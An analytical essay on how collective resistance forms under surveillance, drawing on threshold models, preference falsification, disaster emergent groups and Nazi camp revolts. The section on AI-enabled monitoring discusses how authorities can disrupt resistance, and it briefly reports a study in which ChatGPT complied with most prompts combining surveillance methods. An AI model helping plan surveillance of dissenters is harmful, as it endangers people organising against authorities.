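# Where collective resistance to AI-enabled surveillance and control is likely to emerge

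## How collective resistance forms and where monitoring can interrupt it

People living under an authority that watches and controls them sometimes organise against it unprompted. They march, hide fugitives, refuse the work that enforcement needs, or ignore a rule in such numbers that nobody can enforce it. Collective counter-power is the ability of many people acting together to block, slow or reverse an authority's actions. Many authorities now use AI-enabled monitoring, in which software identifies people, links records or flags behaviour that staff would otherwise have to find. Whether this monitoring prevents collective resistance or changes how people resist is an empirical question, and answering it requires understanding how resistance forms.

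In open protest, the most familiar form, people gather in public and show the authority, and each other, how many they are. Mutual aid is less visible. Milan (2024), in *Resistance in the data-driven society*, gives the example of Dutch citizens who hid and fed Jews as deportations intensified in 1942. Such help sometimes comes from an emergent group, meaning one that forms to deal with a crisis. Dispersed everyday refusal, which the political scientist James Scott wrote about in the 1980s, needs no group. Milan's examples include enslaved Africans in America who worked slowly and feigned illness. Noncooperation is refusal by people whose work or obedience a ruler needs. For example, when a 2006 European directive required internet providers to store records of their users' traffic, some activists who ran servers did not store them.

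These forms of resistance differ greatly in how much they depend on numbers. A clerk can lose a file alone, but marching alone achieves little and is dangerous. Most of the theory concerns actions like marches, which need many participants.

### Participation thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, observed that joining a riot becomes less risky as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter. A person's participation threshold is the number or share of others who must already be acting before that person joins. People with a threshold of 0, whom Granovetter called instigators, act even if no one else does. Respectable citizens with a lot to lose might join only after 80% or 90% of the crowd has.

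Suppose a hundred people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. These thresholds cover every whole number from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all hundred have joined. This is called a cascade, because each person who joins brings the number up to someone else's threshold. If a second person with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter, since everyone else needs at least two people to have joined first. That change stops the cascade even though it raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

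Granovetter warned that outsiders can misjudge the people in a crowd by what the crowd does. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lunatic, although the two crowds have nearly the same members.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share acting at step t. At the next step, everyone whose threshold is at or below r(t) will be acting, so r(t+1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when a step adds nobody, which gives the equilibrium condition r = F(r). In the first crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and so on, so the process stops only at 100%. In the second crowd, F(1%) is still 1%, so it stops there. But if any other person joined the instigator, the two people with threshold 2 would follow, and then everybody else. The second crowd therefore has two equilibria, 1% and 100%, and which one it reaches depends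 on how many people are acting at the start.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions with an average threshold of 25. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He could explain the jump mathematically but said he saw no obvious sociological reason for it. The outcome also depends on who happens to turn up. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city with evenly spaced thresholds, 37% of them contain no instigator, and another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. Over half of the crowds therefore produce one rioter or none, even though all the crowds are drawn from the same population.

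Existing ties can make people more or less likely to join. Suppose a woman with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people out of 100 acting. If she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and she counts friends double, she perceives 63 out of 120 acting, or 52.5%, and joins. But friends who haven't joined also count double. When Granovetter's group simulated friendships in the evenly spaced crowd, the most common result for most settings was a single rioter, because people held back when their friends had not yet joined.

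On this account, a watcher who removed one well-placed person could stop a revolt. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) traced much of this fragility to the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They ran simulations in which people sometimes joined slightly too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3%. In groups of 100 at Granovetter's critical spread, exact thresholds produced near-total participation in a quarter of the runs and failure in the rest. With the small errors, the runs converged on full participation within about 25 steps. Groups of 1,000 reached it in 10 steps, while outcomes in groups of 10 remained hard to predict. Errors could even start a cascade in a group with too few instigators, which they called spontaneous instigation.

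These are computer simulations in which the modeller picks the error rate. That rate does not fall when the penalty rises, whereas real people who fear prison probably act on impulse less often. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that removing the known organisers of a large and willing population can keep it quiet permanently.

### Why a quiet population is hard to read

All of this assumes that somebody knows the thresholds, and *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) explains why usually nobody does. It separates people's private preference, which is what they would choose in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. Preference falsification is when people publicly say something other than what they privately want because of the consequences they expect. In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and penalties of a public stance, which depend on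 how many others share it, against the discomfort of professing something false. The model leaves out any hope of changing the government, since one person's stance barely affects whether the government changes.

Discontent alone does not start open opposition. In one of Kuran's hypothetical societies, a fifth of the population privately wants complete change, but open opposition is zero. If people expect the opposition to have less than 15% support, that expectation falls back to zero. If something convinces them that it has more than 15%, support rises to 100%. Kuran measured "revolutionary potential" on a scale from 0 to 1, as the possible shift in support minus the jump in expectations needed to trigger it, so this society scores 0.85. Another, which needs a jump to 50% and would settle at 80%, scores 0.3. The two look the same from the outside because nobody is protesting in either.

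His main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would stay in power.

The theory of preference falsification is very hard to test before an upheaval, because people who stay silent out of fear look the same from outside as people who are content. Yet an analyst can invoke it after any upheaval. Kuran made a related complaint about historians. Once a revolution has exposed the hidden conflicts, he argued, almost anyone can write an account in which it was inevitable.

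In Kuran's model, people respond to the support they expect, and their expectations depend on what they know about each other. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) bases its argument on common knowledge, meaning that everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In one example, two colleagues are separated on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement invites them for a drink. Each will get off only if the other does, so both may hear the invitation and still stay on because neither is sure the other heard. People deciding whether to protest face the same problem when they want to march only if enough others will.

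People can badly misjudge each other's views even without censorship. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most whites in their area did. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe, 2015) describes an experiment by Eric Arias in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, with an audio soap opera against violence towards women. Attitudes did not change significantly among people who heard it on a CD player at home, but they did change when it was played over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting. This fits the theory, though listening with others may also affect people in other ways, and a change in attitude does not show that people would join a protest.

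An older objection is that protest is a free-rider problem. Someone who would rather stay home and enjoy the results, whatever others do, has no more reason to march after learning that a million people will. Chwe replied that even then, the usual remedy is for people to reward those who take part and shame those who don't, which they will do only if others do too. So there is a coordination problem either way. The mix of free riding and coordination probably varies from case to case, and the more a case resembles free riding, the less common knowledge will help protest form.

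### Safety in numbers

Safety in numbers is the fall in each participant's risk of punishment as the crowd grows. Granovetter and Chwe both rely on it, and it is the part of the theory that cameras most directly threaten. In a hypothetical example, police can arrest 200 people on the day of a protest. Cameras also let them identify 30% of any crowd after the fact, from recordings or phone data, and the courts can take 1,000 of the resulting cases.

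| Crowd | Risk of arrest on the day | People identified afterwards | Risk of identification | Risk of a court case after identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 60 | 30% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 600 | 30% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 1% | 6,000 | 30% | 5% |

If street arrests are the only risk, someone who will accept a 5% chance of arrest joins once the crowd reaches 4,000. If there are also cameras and this person fears identification itself, no crowd is large enough for them to join, and their threshold in the threshold model becomes infinite.

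The last column shows how much protection people still get from being in a large crowd. Courts and jails have a fixed capacity, so above about 3,300 people the risk of a court case starts to fall again as the crowd grows. This protects people only from penalties that need a court. If an authority can dismiss people from public jobs, withdraw a permit or send out fines automatically, the capacity limit is much higher, and the fourth column is the relevant one.

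Applying the same 30% to everyone is also unrealistic. Real systems will recognise some faces more easily than others, and an authority with 6,000 names can choose which of them to pursue. It might pursue only the organisers, leaving ordinary marchers nearly as safe as before. People also act on the risk they believe they face, which may be much higher or lower than the true risk.

### Where monitoring can act

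Monitoring can interrupt collective resistance well before anyone protests in public. People learn in private talk that others share a grievance, and they become less candid if they think someone is listening. Monitoring does not have to be thorough to have this effect, which may be why some authorities advertise it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) quotes China's internet regulator telling users that "the cyber police are right by your side". Close circles of friends have the most to lose. Chwe observed that news travels slowly in these circles, but that they are good at producing common knowledge because your friends know each other and you know what they have heard. Suspicion that one friend informs, or that software reads the group's messages, damages the group's ability to produce common knowledge.

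The authorities can also interrupt resistance by removing first movers, the people whose thresholds are low enough that they would protest when few others have joined. Preventive detention does this by holding people before a protest because the authorities expect them to attend. Live facial recognition, which matches faces in a camera feed against a watchlist as people pass, has the same effect if police stop a listed person on the way. Simulations by Macy and Evtushenko suggest that removing first movers works better on small groups than on large ones.

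It also matters whether the public sees the arrests. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) models a regime facing an activist who may be good or bad from the public's point of view. The public protests only if it expects to gain more than it loses by protesting, given what it believes about the activist. When repression is easy enough to hide, the regime secretly represses every organised activist, good or bad. When it represses in the open, the public may conclude that the activist was bad and stay at home. But if people expect to hear of either a concession or an arrest and hear of neither, they may suspect that there were activists and that something happened to them. Monitoring that finds organisers before they have a following plausibly makes repression easier to hide, though this is an inference that the model does not test.

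Resistance also depends on visible numbers, because a crowd that nobody else sees cannot meet anyone's threshold for joining. Chwe pointed out that this is why censors target public communication most heavily, including flags and graffiti. His best example, which involves no surveillance, is the price of bread in Egypt. Anwar el-Sadat set off major riots when he tried to raise it in 1977. Later governments gradually shrank the loaf or mixed in cheaper flour. Each buyer could notice a smaller loaf, but not how many other people had noticed. Social media have the opposite effect, since a person who sees a call to march there can also see that others have seen it. The same posts also give an authority an early count of the people who are interested.

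Punishing people after a protest works through the calculation shown in the table, and it also affects the next protest, because those who stayed at home see what happens to those who went. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* reports that authorities in many countries have used facial recognition to track and arrest protesters, with a chilling effect on others. Economists have tried to measure how large that effect is in China and whether it reduces unrest.

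### When monitoring makes people angrier

A threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining outweigh the risks, and monitoring can change both. Cameras make joining riskier, but they can also lower the threshold by offending people or making staying at home feel like consent. Backlash is an increase in resistance caused by repression or surveillance.

In Granovetter's second crowd, all hundred people would join if a new surveillance measure angered one of the two people with threshold 2 enough to lower that threshold to 1. In the first crowd, if new cameras raised everybody's threshold by one, nobody would act. If the two boldest people kept their old thresholds of 0 and 1 while everyone else's rose, those two would act and nobody would follow, because the next person would now need three companions. In this model, anger among people who were going to protest anyway achieves little.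 It has to reach people with slightly higher thresholds, and a poll showing that the public on average dislikes the cameras would not reveal whether it had.

There is good evidence that surveillance can become a grievance in its own right. Milan cites the leaks by Edward Snowden, the American contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, as a turning point in how citizens saw such programmes. She also describes the Hong Kong protesters who in 2019 pulled down "smart lampposts" that they feared contained facial recognition software. Neither case shows how large the backlash was. The Hong Kong protesters had already mobilised against an extradition bill, so the lampposts became another target for an existing movement. Milan also cautions that resistance to data collection may be harder to organise and may look futile because the practices it opposes are so diffuse.

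### What AI adds

Secret police kept files, read letters and photographed crowds long before facial recognition existed. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) say in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that AI systems extend the reach of authoritarian practices, cut their cost and make it harder to say who is accountable, but do not originate them. They compared six systems in six countries, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, Russia's Sfera and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found features that enable abuse in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected those features to differ sharply between the two.

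The first change is that surveillance takes less money and labour. When a person has to follow each suspect or look through each hour of film, an authority must choose whom to watch, and most people can assume they are not being watched. Software makes that assumption less safe. Sania and colleagues describe the fall in cost and labour as dramatic, but they take this from earlier work and do not measure it themselves.

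The 30% in the table is plausible only because police can now identify people at scale. They could always have named some of the people in a photograph of 20,000, given enough officers and months. A matching system does the first pass in a fraction of the time, but its errors can send police to the wrong person's door.

Linked records matter most after someone has been identified. Sania and colleagues list the takeover of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment among the main features that enable abuse. An authority that can link a face to a job, an address and a benefit claim can punish that person without going to court. Linked records also feed predictive systems that flag likely dissenters before they have done anything. Human review of those flags can fail, and the comparison found cases where staff followed the rules so poorly that their oversight had no effect.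 General-purpose chatbots may also make surveillance easier to plan. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), the model complied with 91.7% of prompts that combined several surveillance methods, though the set contained only twelve.

Rulers who use AI-enabled surveillance still depend on other people's cooperation. After a system identifies someone, people have to make the arrest, hear the case and run the jail, and others have to maintain the system. Some writers expect automation to end rulers' need for this cooperation. The conduct of technology workers provides a partial test of that claim.

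Better monitoring does not solve the problem that Kuran described either. Cameras and message filters record people's public preferences, meaning what they do and say where they think someone may be watching. Even a complete register of last year's demonstrators gives little information about the thresholds of those who stayed at home, and in Granovetter's model a difference in one person's threshold can decide the outcome. Software that reads private messages would come closer to capturing what people really want, but only while they believed the messages were private. Once they stop believing it, they falsify their preferences there too, so the authority learns less about what they want even as it collects more data. The Shah had a brutal secret police, yet in June 1978 he still believed that the demonstrators belonged to a fanatical fringe.

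## Disasters: why new groups form in some crises and not in others

When an earthquake or a flood hits a town, people who have never worked together often start doing so within hours. Social scientists have studied this since the 1950s. In most of the disasters they describe, no authority punishes people for joining in, so the fear of punishment central to Granovetter's threshold model is largely absent. New groups still form in some crises and not in others, so fear of punishment is not the only thing that stops people from organising.

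### When official help is missing

The Disaster Research Center, which opened at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware, did much of the early work. Its study *Group Emergence in Community Crises* (1969) compared three local emergencies in which new groups formed with two in which none did. It proposed that social-psychological, cultural and structural conditions help groups to form. As sociologists generally use these terms, social-psychological conditions are what people perceive and feel, such as whether they think something urgent needs doing. Cultural conditions are shared norms, such as whether it seems proper for ordinary citizens to step in. Structural conditions concern how a community is organised, including whether any existing body can do the job and whether people have ties through which they can start a group.

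Two crises without new groups are too few to show whether all three conditions are necessary or which matters most. Later work supports the structural condition best. *Emergent groups and spontaneous volunteers in urban disaster response* (Twigg and Mosel, 2017) reviewed 120 documents from around the world and concluded that emergent groups appear when people see a need for urgent action that others, especially official organisations, are not meeting.

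Earthquakes show this most clearly, because they come without warning and block the roads that rescue teams would use. A study of seven settlements hit by the 1980 earthquake in southern Italy found that untrained survivors from the same village had saved 90% of the people rescued from collapsed buildings. In Kobe, Japan, in 1995, local people freed an estimated 60% to 90% of the trapped people before the emergency services arrived. In one survey of survivors of the 1999 Marmara earthquake in Turkey, which killed more than 17,000 people, 34% said that most of their immediate help came from family, neighbours and their own efforts, while 10.3% mentioned the state.

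Those figures measure who was nearby more than who organised, since a man can dig out his brother without a group. But Twigg and Mosel describe a typical sequence in which groups do form. In the first minutes, the rescuers are whoever was near the building. Over the next few hours, people with existing ties to each other or to the neighbourhood join them, and trained teams come later. Those ties help because neighbours know the layout of the street and roughly where each person would have been at that time of day.

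The evidence that groups form to fill gaps is somewhat circular. Forrest (1974), in *Structural Differentiation in Emergent Groups*, studied five groups that formed during brush fires in California in 1970. He assumed that groups emerge when a crisis creates a need that existing organisations can't or won't meet, so he asked command posts and relief agencies which needs were going unmet and looked for groups there. This was a sensible way to find groups that may dissolve within days, but it was very unlikely to find groups that formed for other reasons or that officials had never heard of.

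### Groups that form outside the emergency

Rescue groups have a simple task that hardly anyone opposes, so they are less relevant to resistance to an authority than groups that form before a disaster to prevent it, or afterwards to influence the recovery. The Disaster Research Center began a national study of such groups in 1981 and excluded search and rescue teams.

For *Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster Preparedness and Recovery Activities* (Quarantelli, 1983), researchers collected names of groups, mostly from government agencies that dealt with citizens, and then chose a mixture of natural and technological hazards and of rural and urban places. They allowed at most eight groups per hazard, five per state and two per community. The first three dozen or so groups included some concerned with flash floods in Harlan, Kentucky, a coal fire in Centralia, Pennsylvania, and hazardous waste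 in Woburn, Massachusetts. For each group, the team typically contacted about 20 people, including core members, occasional members, officials and local journalists, and taped at least a dozen interviews.

They eventually interviewed members of more than 50 groups and telephoned selected members again a year later. In *Citizen Groups and Hazardous Waste*, Quarantelli (1987) reported the results as 122 propositions about an idealised group, which is why many of them describe what "most" groups did without giving a count. He considered three factors particularly important in starting a group: initiative by core leaders, an event that people could define as a threat, and supportive activities.

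The leaders had talked the most in early conversations, and the others came to expect them to carry on. Few leaders had sought the role. The core seldom had more than half a dozen members, who did nearly all the work.

Groups could form in response to an actual disaster or a persuasive account of a possible one, but only if people saw it as a danger to their own homes and families. News stories often started conversations about the danger, but media attention alone was not enough to produce a group. When experts openly disagreed about how bad the outcome might be, fewer people wanted to join.

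Churches lent the groups rooms, and university staff explained the science. Local reporters and some officials gave core members information and advice, often secretly. Hardly any of the groups had much money, and Quarantelli concluded that they needed very little.

Most groups had no founding date, because they grew out of informal talk among neighbours over a long period. Quarantelli called prior social networks crucial at this stage, because nearly all early contact was between people who already knew each other. Members were mainly middle-class and more often homeowners than tenants, and a disproportionate number were women. The poorest residents seldom took part, and the researchers found few members from ethnic minorities. Some of this may reflect which groups the researchers managed to study, since they looked for groups made up mainly of minorities but had limited success finding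 them. But poor people are unlikely to be safer from floods and toxic waste than better-off people, so danger alone probably doesn't explain who organised.

These groups also needed far fewer people than a march does. The typical group had under 100 members, and a group's size did not seem to affect how powerful or legitimate outsiders thought it was. In the threshold model, someone who would march only with thousands of others might sign a letter about a landfill once two or three friends had.

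The study is more informative about how groups develop than about why they form, because the researchers picked groups that already existed. They could not tell how many towns with a similar landfill and similar neighbours had formed no group. *A Structural Analysis of the Emergence and Non-Emergence of Citizens' Groups*, a paper from the same project, offered hypotheses about such cases but did not test them.

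### How questions to officials turned into conflict

At first, many of the groups believed that officials would solve the problem once someone pointed it out, so they asked questions and made few demands. Often they did not know who was responsible, so they wrote to everyone from township officials to the U.S. president, and usually got little response. Core members tended to see this as a denial of their rights, or as a cover-up of incompetence or illegality.

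Few groups started out hostile, but Quarantelli found that a majority became what he called conflict groups, and that being ignored or rebuffed was a very important reason. Groups in conflict rarely made peace. Either the group disappeared or an outside event settled the dispute. Conflict here meant public dispute. Violence was extremely rare, and the great majority of members thought it wrong.

The evidence that officials create their own opponents by not answering letters is weaker than it looks. According to the interim report, almost every group felt ignored or rebuffed when it first approached outsiders, so that experience can't explain why only some turned to conflict. Quarantelli also found that elected officials did not ignore the groups, although core members thought they did, and that any response tended to encourage a group to do more. A polite reply might therefore have kept a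 campaign going as well as silence did.

Having someone to blame may matter more. Green, Neal and Quarantelli, in *Disaster-Related Emergent Citizen Groups*, looked closely at 12 of the groups. Six were dealing with natural hazards such as floods, landslides and a tornado, and none of them came into conflict with other organisations. The other six were fighting toxic waste or uranium mining, and conflict appeared only among the urban groups, not the two rural ones. One explanation they suggested is that people can act together against a company or an agency but not against a flood. The other is that rural and urban organisations normally settle disputes differently.

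This finding is based on four groups at most, and the researchers chose the 12 because they had worked on them personally. It is also in some tension with Quarantelli's statement that the type of hazard made little difference, although he too thought technological hazards had more potential to cause conflict.

The results on success are also hard to reconcile. Of the 12 groups, seven had reached their goal, four seemed likely to, and one had failed. Yet according to the interim report, few groups achieve their original goals. Changes in the groups' goals may partly explain the difference. Residents who could not stop a plant, for instance, might ask for a role in monitoring its safety. Quarantelli noticed that groups often came to count it as a victory when officials merely admitted there was a problem.

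All of these groups were American, and none faced serious repression. Nearly everyone let the researchers tape the interviews. The exceptions were a few members of groups opposing nuclear plants, who still agreed to talk without the recorder. Members' main worry about their public image was that neighbours might think them radical. Quarantelli doubted that the findings would apply to other societies. He expected people everywhere to notice threats to their families and to resent officials who failed to act, but he pointed out that not every state lets citizens organise openly. He called these untested hypotheses.

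### Katrina and the fear of disorder

Hurricane Katrina, which flooded most of New Orleans in August 2005, is the best-known case of disagreement between officials and the public over how ordinary people behave in a disaster. *Finding and Framing Katrina*, an essay from the Social Science Research Council, argues that journalists arrived with assumptions about disasters, including widespread looting, a lack of authority and inevitable disorder, and that these assumptions shaped their reporting.

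*Rising to the Challenges of a Catastrophe* (Rodríguez, Trainor and Quarantelli, 2006) drew on a large database of media reports, government documents and other sources, and found that most of the improvised behaviour it examined was helpful. This agrees with decades of earlier research. Twigg and Mosel report that panic and looting happen in disasters but are not typical, and that people usually become more united and generous. However, "most" is a judgement about recorded behaviour, not a measured share of everything people did. The same act can also be interpreted in two ways, since a man carrying water out of a flooded shop may be robbing it or supplying his street.

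If the public mostly behaves well, the fear of disorder needs its own explanation. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that people in authority may fear that the public will panic, cause it to panic, or panic themselves. Other writers now call this elite panic. Clarke and Chess drew on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and described their argument as "evocative, not definitive".

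Elite panic could be one way that disasters lead to resistance. Officials who expect a mob will probably withhold information and post guards where people wanted help. This gives residents a grievance against the authorities, separate from the harm done by the disaster. There is slight evidence of this from New Orleans, where, according to Twigg and Mosel, some members of emergent groups felt they had to challenge what they saw as racial bias by local police.

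Residents can fear disorder too. After the 2010 earthquake in Concepción, Chile, residents of some neighbourhoods closed off their streets because they were afraid of looters, and some groups may have formed to loot. Officials can also have good reasons to turn volunteers away. After the 1995 earthquake on Sakhalin, Russia, volunteers without proper equipment made it harder to get some victims out. Restrictions imposed out of fear can look the same from outside as reasonable ones, so it is easy to blame elite panic after the event.

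### What followed the rescue in Mexico City and Wenchuan

The Mexico City earthquake of 1985 produced one of the largest volunteer efforts on record. Twigg and Mosel cite an estimate that 10% of the city's population, or 2 million people, helped at some point. Many hundreds of groups, some of them brigades of coworkers, dominated the response and acted independently of each other. The authorities could not have run this effort, and some tried to limit it for the volunteers' safety. A Red Cross official recalled being sent to the disaster zone to stop adolescents from attempting rescues.

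The volunteer estimate for Mexico City does not establish whether the rescue brigades led to the tenants' movements that made demands about housing, although commentators often treat the city as the classic case of rescue turning into politics. The estimate includes anyone who helped at any time, even a student who handed out food for an afternoon. Tenants who already had a quarrel with their landlords might have organised even if they had never joined a brigade. Showing that the brigades led to the movements would require finding the same people, or at least the same networks, in both.

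Mass volunteering does not have to lead to confrontation. Between 630,000 and 1.4 million volunteers came to Kobe in the months after the 1995 earthquake, many of them students on a break from classes. The Japanese government, which had left little room for the public in disaster work, reformed its disaster legislation to recognise volunteers and created an annual national day for disaster prevention and volunteering. By contrast, after a slow start in 1999, Turkey's government intervened firmly to control what independent organisations did and said.

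After the Wenchuan earthquake of 2008, tens of thousands of people in China joined voluntary relief groups, although independent volunteering had been rare there. The authorities broadly tolerated the effort, but some local governments refused to let groups into the disaster area or to share information with them. One official complained that soldiers ended up looking after the volunteers instead of doing relief work. Some researchers nevertheless believe that the effort helped local governments to trust civil society organisations.

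Twigg and Mosel, citing Amnesty International among others, report that officials took more restrictive measures against bereaved parents than against the volunteers. The parents wanted to know how well the collapsed school buildings had been built. Twigg and Mosel do not say how many parents were involved or what each measure was, so the case does not show how harshly officials treated the parents.

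A plausible reason for the distinction is that the volunteers supplied labour the state needed, while the parents were asking a question whose answer might incriminate officials. Their question also shifted attention from the earthquake, a natural hazard, to badly built schools, which were somebody's fault. In the American cases, human-made hazards were the ones that led to conflict. After the 2022 fire in Urumqi, which preceded protests in several Chinese cities, people likewise asked whether official decisions had caused deaths.

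The parents also met most of Quarantelli's conditions for a new group. They had lost children in a single, highly visible event. Parents from the same school probably knew each other already, and officials had rebuffed them. But they lacked permission to organise, the condition he had doubted would hold outside the United States.

### Does helping predict resistance?

The number of people who help in a disaster is a poor predictor of how many will later oppose the authorities. Kobe had a vast number of volunteers, and cooperation with the government followed. At Wenchuan, the people who challenged officials were a distinct group with a particular loss, and counting relief volunteers would not have identified them.

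People who help after a disaster will not necessarily resist the authorities, partly because the risks are different. Someone who climbs into a damaged building accepts physical danger for their neighbours, but may not accept arrest or the loss of a job. Rescue also needs little advance coordination because everyone can see the rubble and the people already digging, whereas a would-be protester has to find out whether anyone else will come. Finally, volunteers and the authorities usually both want victims rescued. During the immigration raids in Minneapolis, by contrast, neighbourhood aid arose where residents saw the authorities as the source of the danger.

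Another reason is that the groups often don't last. Twigg and Mosel think most of them dissolve once the crisis is over, and some last only a few hours. Ntontis, Drury and colleagues (2020), in *Endurance or decline of emergent groups following a flood disaster*, start from the finding that survivors form new groups because they feel they share a fate. That feeling may weaken when some families are back in their homes and others are still waiting. Some groups form later, for the recovery, and these have more time to come into dispute with officials. *Formation and Lifespans of Emergent Recovery Groups in Post-Katrina New Orleans* draws on interviews with the founders of twenty such groups.

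Solidarity after a disaster can also leave people out. In Port-au-Prince, after the 2010 Haitian earthquake, groups with strong networks got shelter from aid agencies while poorer and less well-connected people went without. In Tamil Nadu, India, after the 2004 tsunami, social ties sped up recovery for some people but made it harder for women, migrants, Dalits and Muslims, who were already at a disadvantage. Such ties might help one street resist an authority, but they could also make it harder for neighbouring streets to join.

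People who help in a disaster meet others they would not otherwise have met, and learn that those others will turn up. There is evidence from many countries that people who volunteer spontaneously go on to longer commitments. After the Australian bushfires of 2009, for example, 22,000 people registered as volunteers with emergency organisations. This can happen under repressive governments too. When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, under military rule, local groups worked across ethnic, class and religious lines and reached an estimated 350,000 survivors. Twigg and Mosel report that this opened up new space for civil society. Around Khartoum, a few young Sudanese responded to severe floods in 2013 by mobilising more than 7,000 volunteers within weeks. These efforts show that people can organise quickly under such governments when their purpose is relief, but not what they would have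 done if the government had told them to stop.

To predict opposition, it is probably more useful to ask whether survivors blame someone, whether they already know each other, and whether they are making a claim that officials don't want to answer. These are reasonable questions, but no one has tested these factors together on a large set of disasters that includes those in which nobody organised. Most of the research also comes from sudden disasters in politically stable countries, and Twigg and Mosel concluded that very little is known about emergent groups in cities with violent conflict or failing government. There is also little basic information about who volunteers. Researchers studied the age, sex and social class of the Mexico City volunteers in detail, but more than thirty years later nobody had repeated the study for another disaster.

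## Nazi camps and ghettos: revolt under near-total control

Unlike most disaster volunteers, people who organised in the Nazi camps faced death if they were caught, and guards often killed bystanders too. Jewish prisoners still revolted at Treblinka and Sobibór in 1943 and at Auschwitz-Birkenau in 1944, with few weapons and very little chance of escape. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran these camps, was murdering people there with poison gas.

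### Opportunity and threat

These revolts are hard to explain with theories of political opportunity, which expect people to act together when their chance of success improves, for instance because the rulers are divided or have become less repressive. Neither was true of the SS in the camps. *The Role of Threat in Collective Action* (Almeida 2019) contrasts opportunity with threat. People respond to an opportunity because acting together may improve their lives, and to a threat because things will get worse if they do nothing. The sociologist Charles Tilly claimed in 1978 that threat tends to produce more collective action than the "same" amount of opportunity. The quotation marks are Tilly's, and they are needed because threat and opportunity have no common unit of measurement.

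Someone who only wants to live will compare the chance of surviving a revolt with the chance of surviving without one. Of the roughly 600 prisoners at Sobibór, 58 escaped and survived the war, or just under 10%. Those odds are terrible for someone who expects to live, but better than certain death. A revolt can therefore become more attractive as prisoners grow surer they will be killed, even if its chance of success stays the same. Fear of punishment, which raises people's thresholds for joining, also deters them much less when not joining carries the same penalty.

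Some fighters were not trying to survive. The best-known revolt began in April 1943 in the Warsaw ghetto, the district where the Germans had confined the city's Jews, and lasted almost a month. Einwohner (2003) argued in *Opportunity, Honor, and Action in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising of 1943* that the fighters' lack of opportunity made collective resistance possible, because a hopeless situation let them see fighting as a matter of honour. In a later book on the Warsaw, Vilna and Łódź ghettos, Einwohner (2022) concluded that armed resistance came only once activists had decided they had no hope of survival.

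### The three camp revolts

*Threat, Resistance, and Collective Action* (Maher, 2010) examines how movements get from everyday resistance to open collective action. It uses primary and secondary sources to compare how resistance groups at Sobibór, Treblinka and Auschwitz worked and perceived the threat between 1941 and 1945. The revolts at Treblinka and Sobibór involved much of the camp, while the rebels at Auschwitz were prisoners assigned to one crematorium. The figures below come from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jewish Uprisings in Camps* and the National WWII Museum's *Remembering the Sobibor Uprising*.

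| Camp | Date | Prisoners | Escaped | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treblinka | 2 August 1943 | about 1,000 took part | 200 or 300 | about 100 evaded the manhunt |
| Sobibór | 14 October 1943 | about 600 in the camp | about 300 | 58 survived the war |
| Auschwitz-Birkenau | 7 October 1944 | several hundred took part | few, if any | the Germans killed almost all of them |

The two museums disagree about how many people got out of Treblinka, but both imply that about 100 evaded the manhunt. Many of those 100 may have died before the war ended. At Sobibór, the Germans recaptured and shot over 100 of the 300 who got out, so more than 100 others may have initially evaded capture but died later.

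The Sobibór revolt brought together prisoners who knew the camp and prisoners who knew how to fight. Leon Feldhendler, who led the underground group, had been there for almost a year, and his escape plans had repeatedly failed. In September 1943 a train brought about 2,000 people from Minsk, and the SS kept about 80 Soviet soldiers among them alive as labourers, including Alexander Pechersky, a Jewish officer. The soldiers sought out Feldhendler's group, and he gave Pechersky much of the authority over the plan. They revolted less than a month after the train arrived. The SS needed prisoners for construction and to run the workshops, so it had kept alive the people who organised the revolt.

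Only a few prisoners knew about the revolt beforehand. The conspirators killed about a dozen of the camp's staff in secret. Then a kapo, a prisoner whom the Germans had put in charge of others, called everyone to the usual roll-call, and no SS men came. The rest of the camp then realised what was happening. In Chwe's terms, the roll-call produced common knowledge, because each prisoner could see that the others had noticed too. The organisers had not needed to persuade 600 people in advance, which would have greatly increased the risk of betrayal.

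The threat of death may explain why these prisoners revolted, but opportunity affected the timing. The leaders postponed the revolt by a day, to 14 October, because a group of SS men arrived unexpectedly. On the 14th, the commandant and one of his chief assistants happened to be on leave.

The resistance group at Treblinka had heard about the Warsaw uprising before it revolted. Two weeks after the Treblinka revolt, Jews in the Białystok ghetto rebelled. News of one revolt may have encouraged the next, but the sequence is weak evidence of this. The Germans were liquidating ghettos and killing their remaining Jewish workers during 1943, so people in different places had the same reason to act at about the same time.

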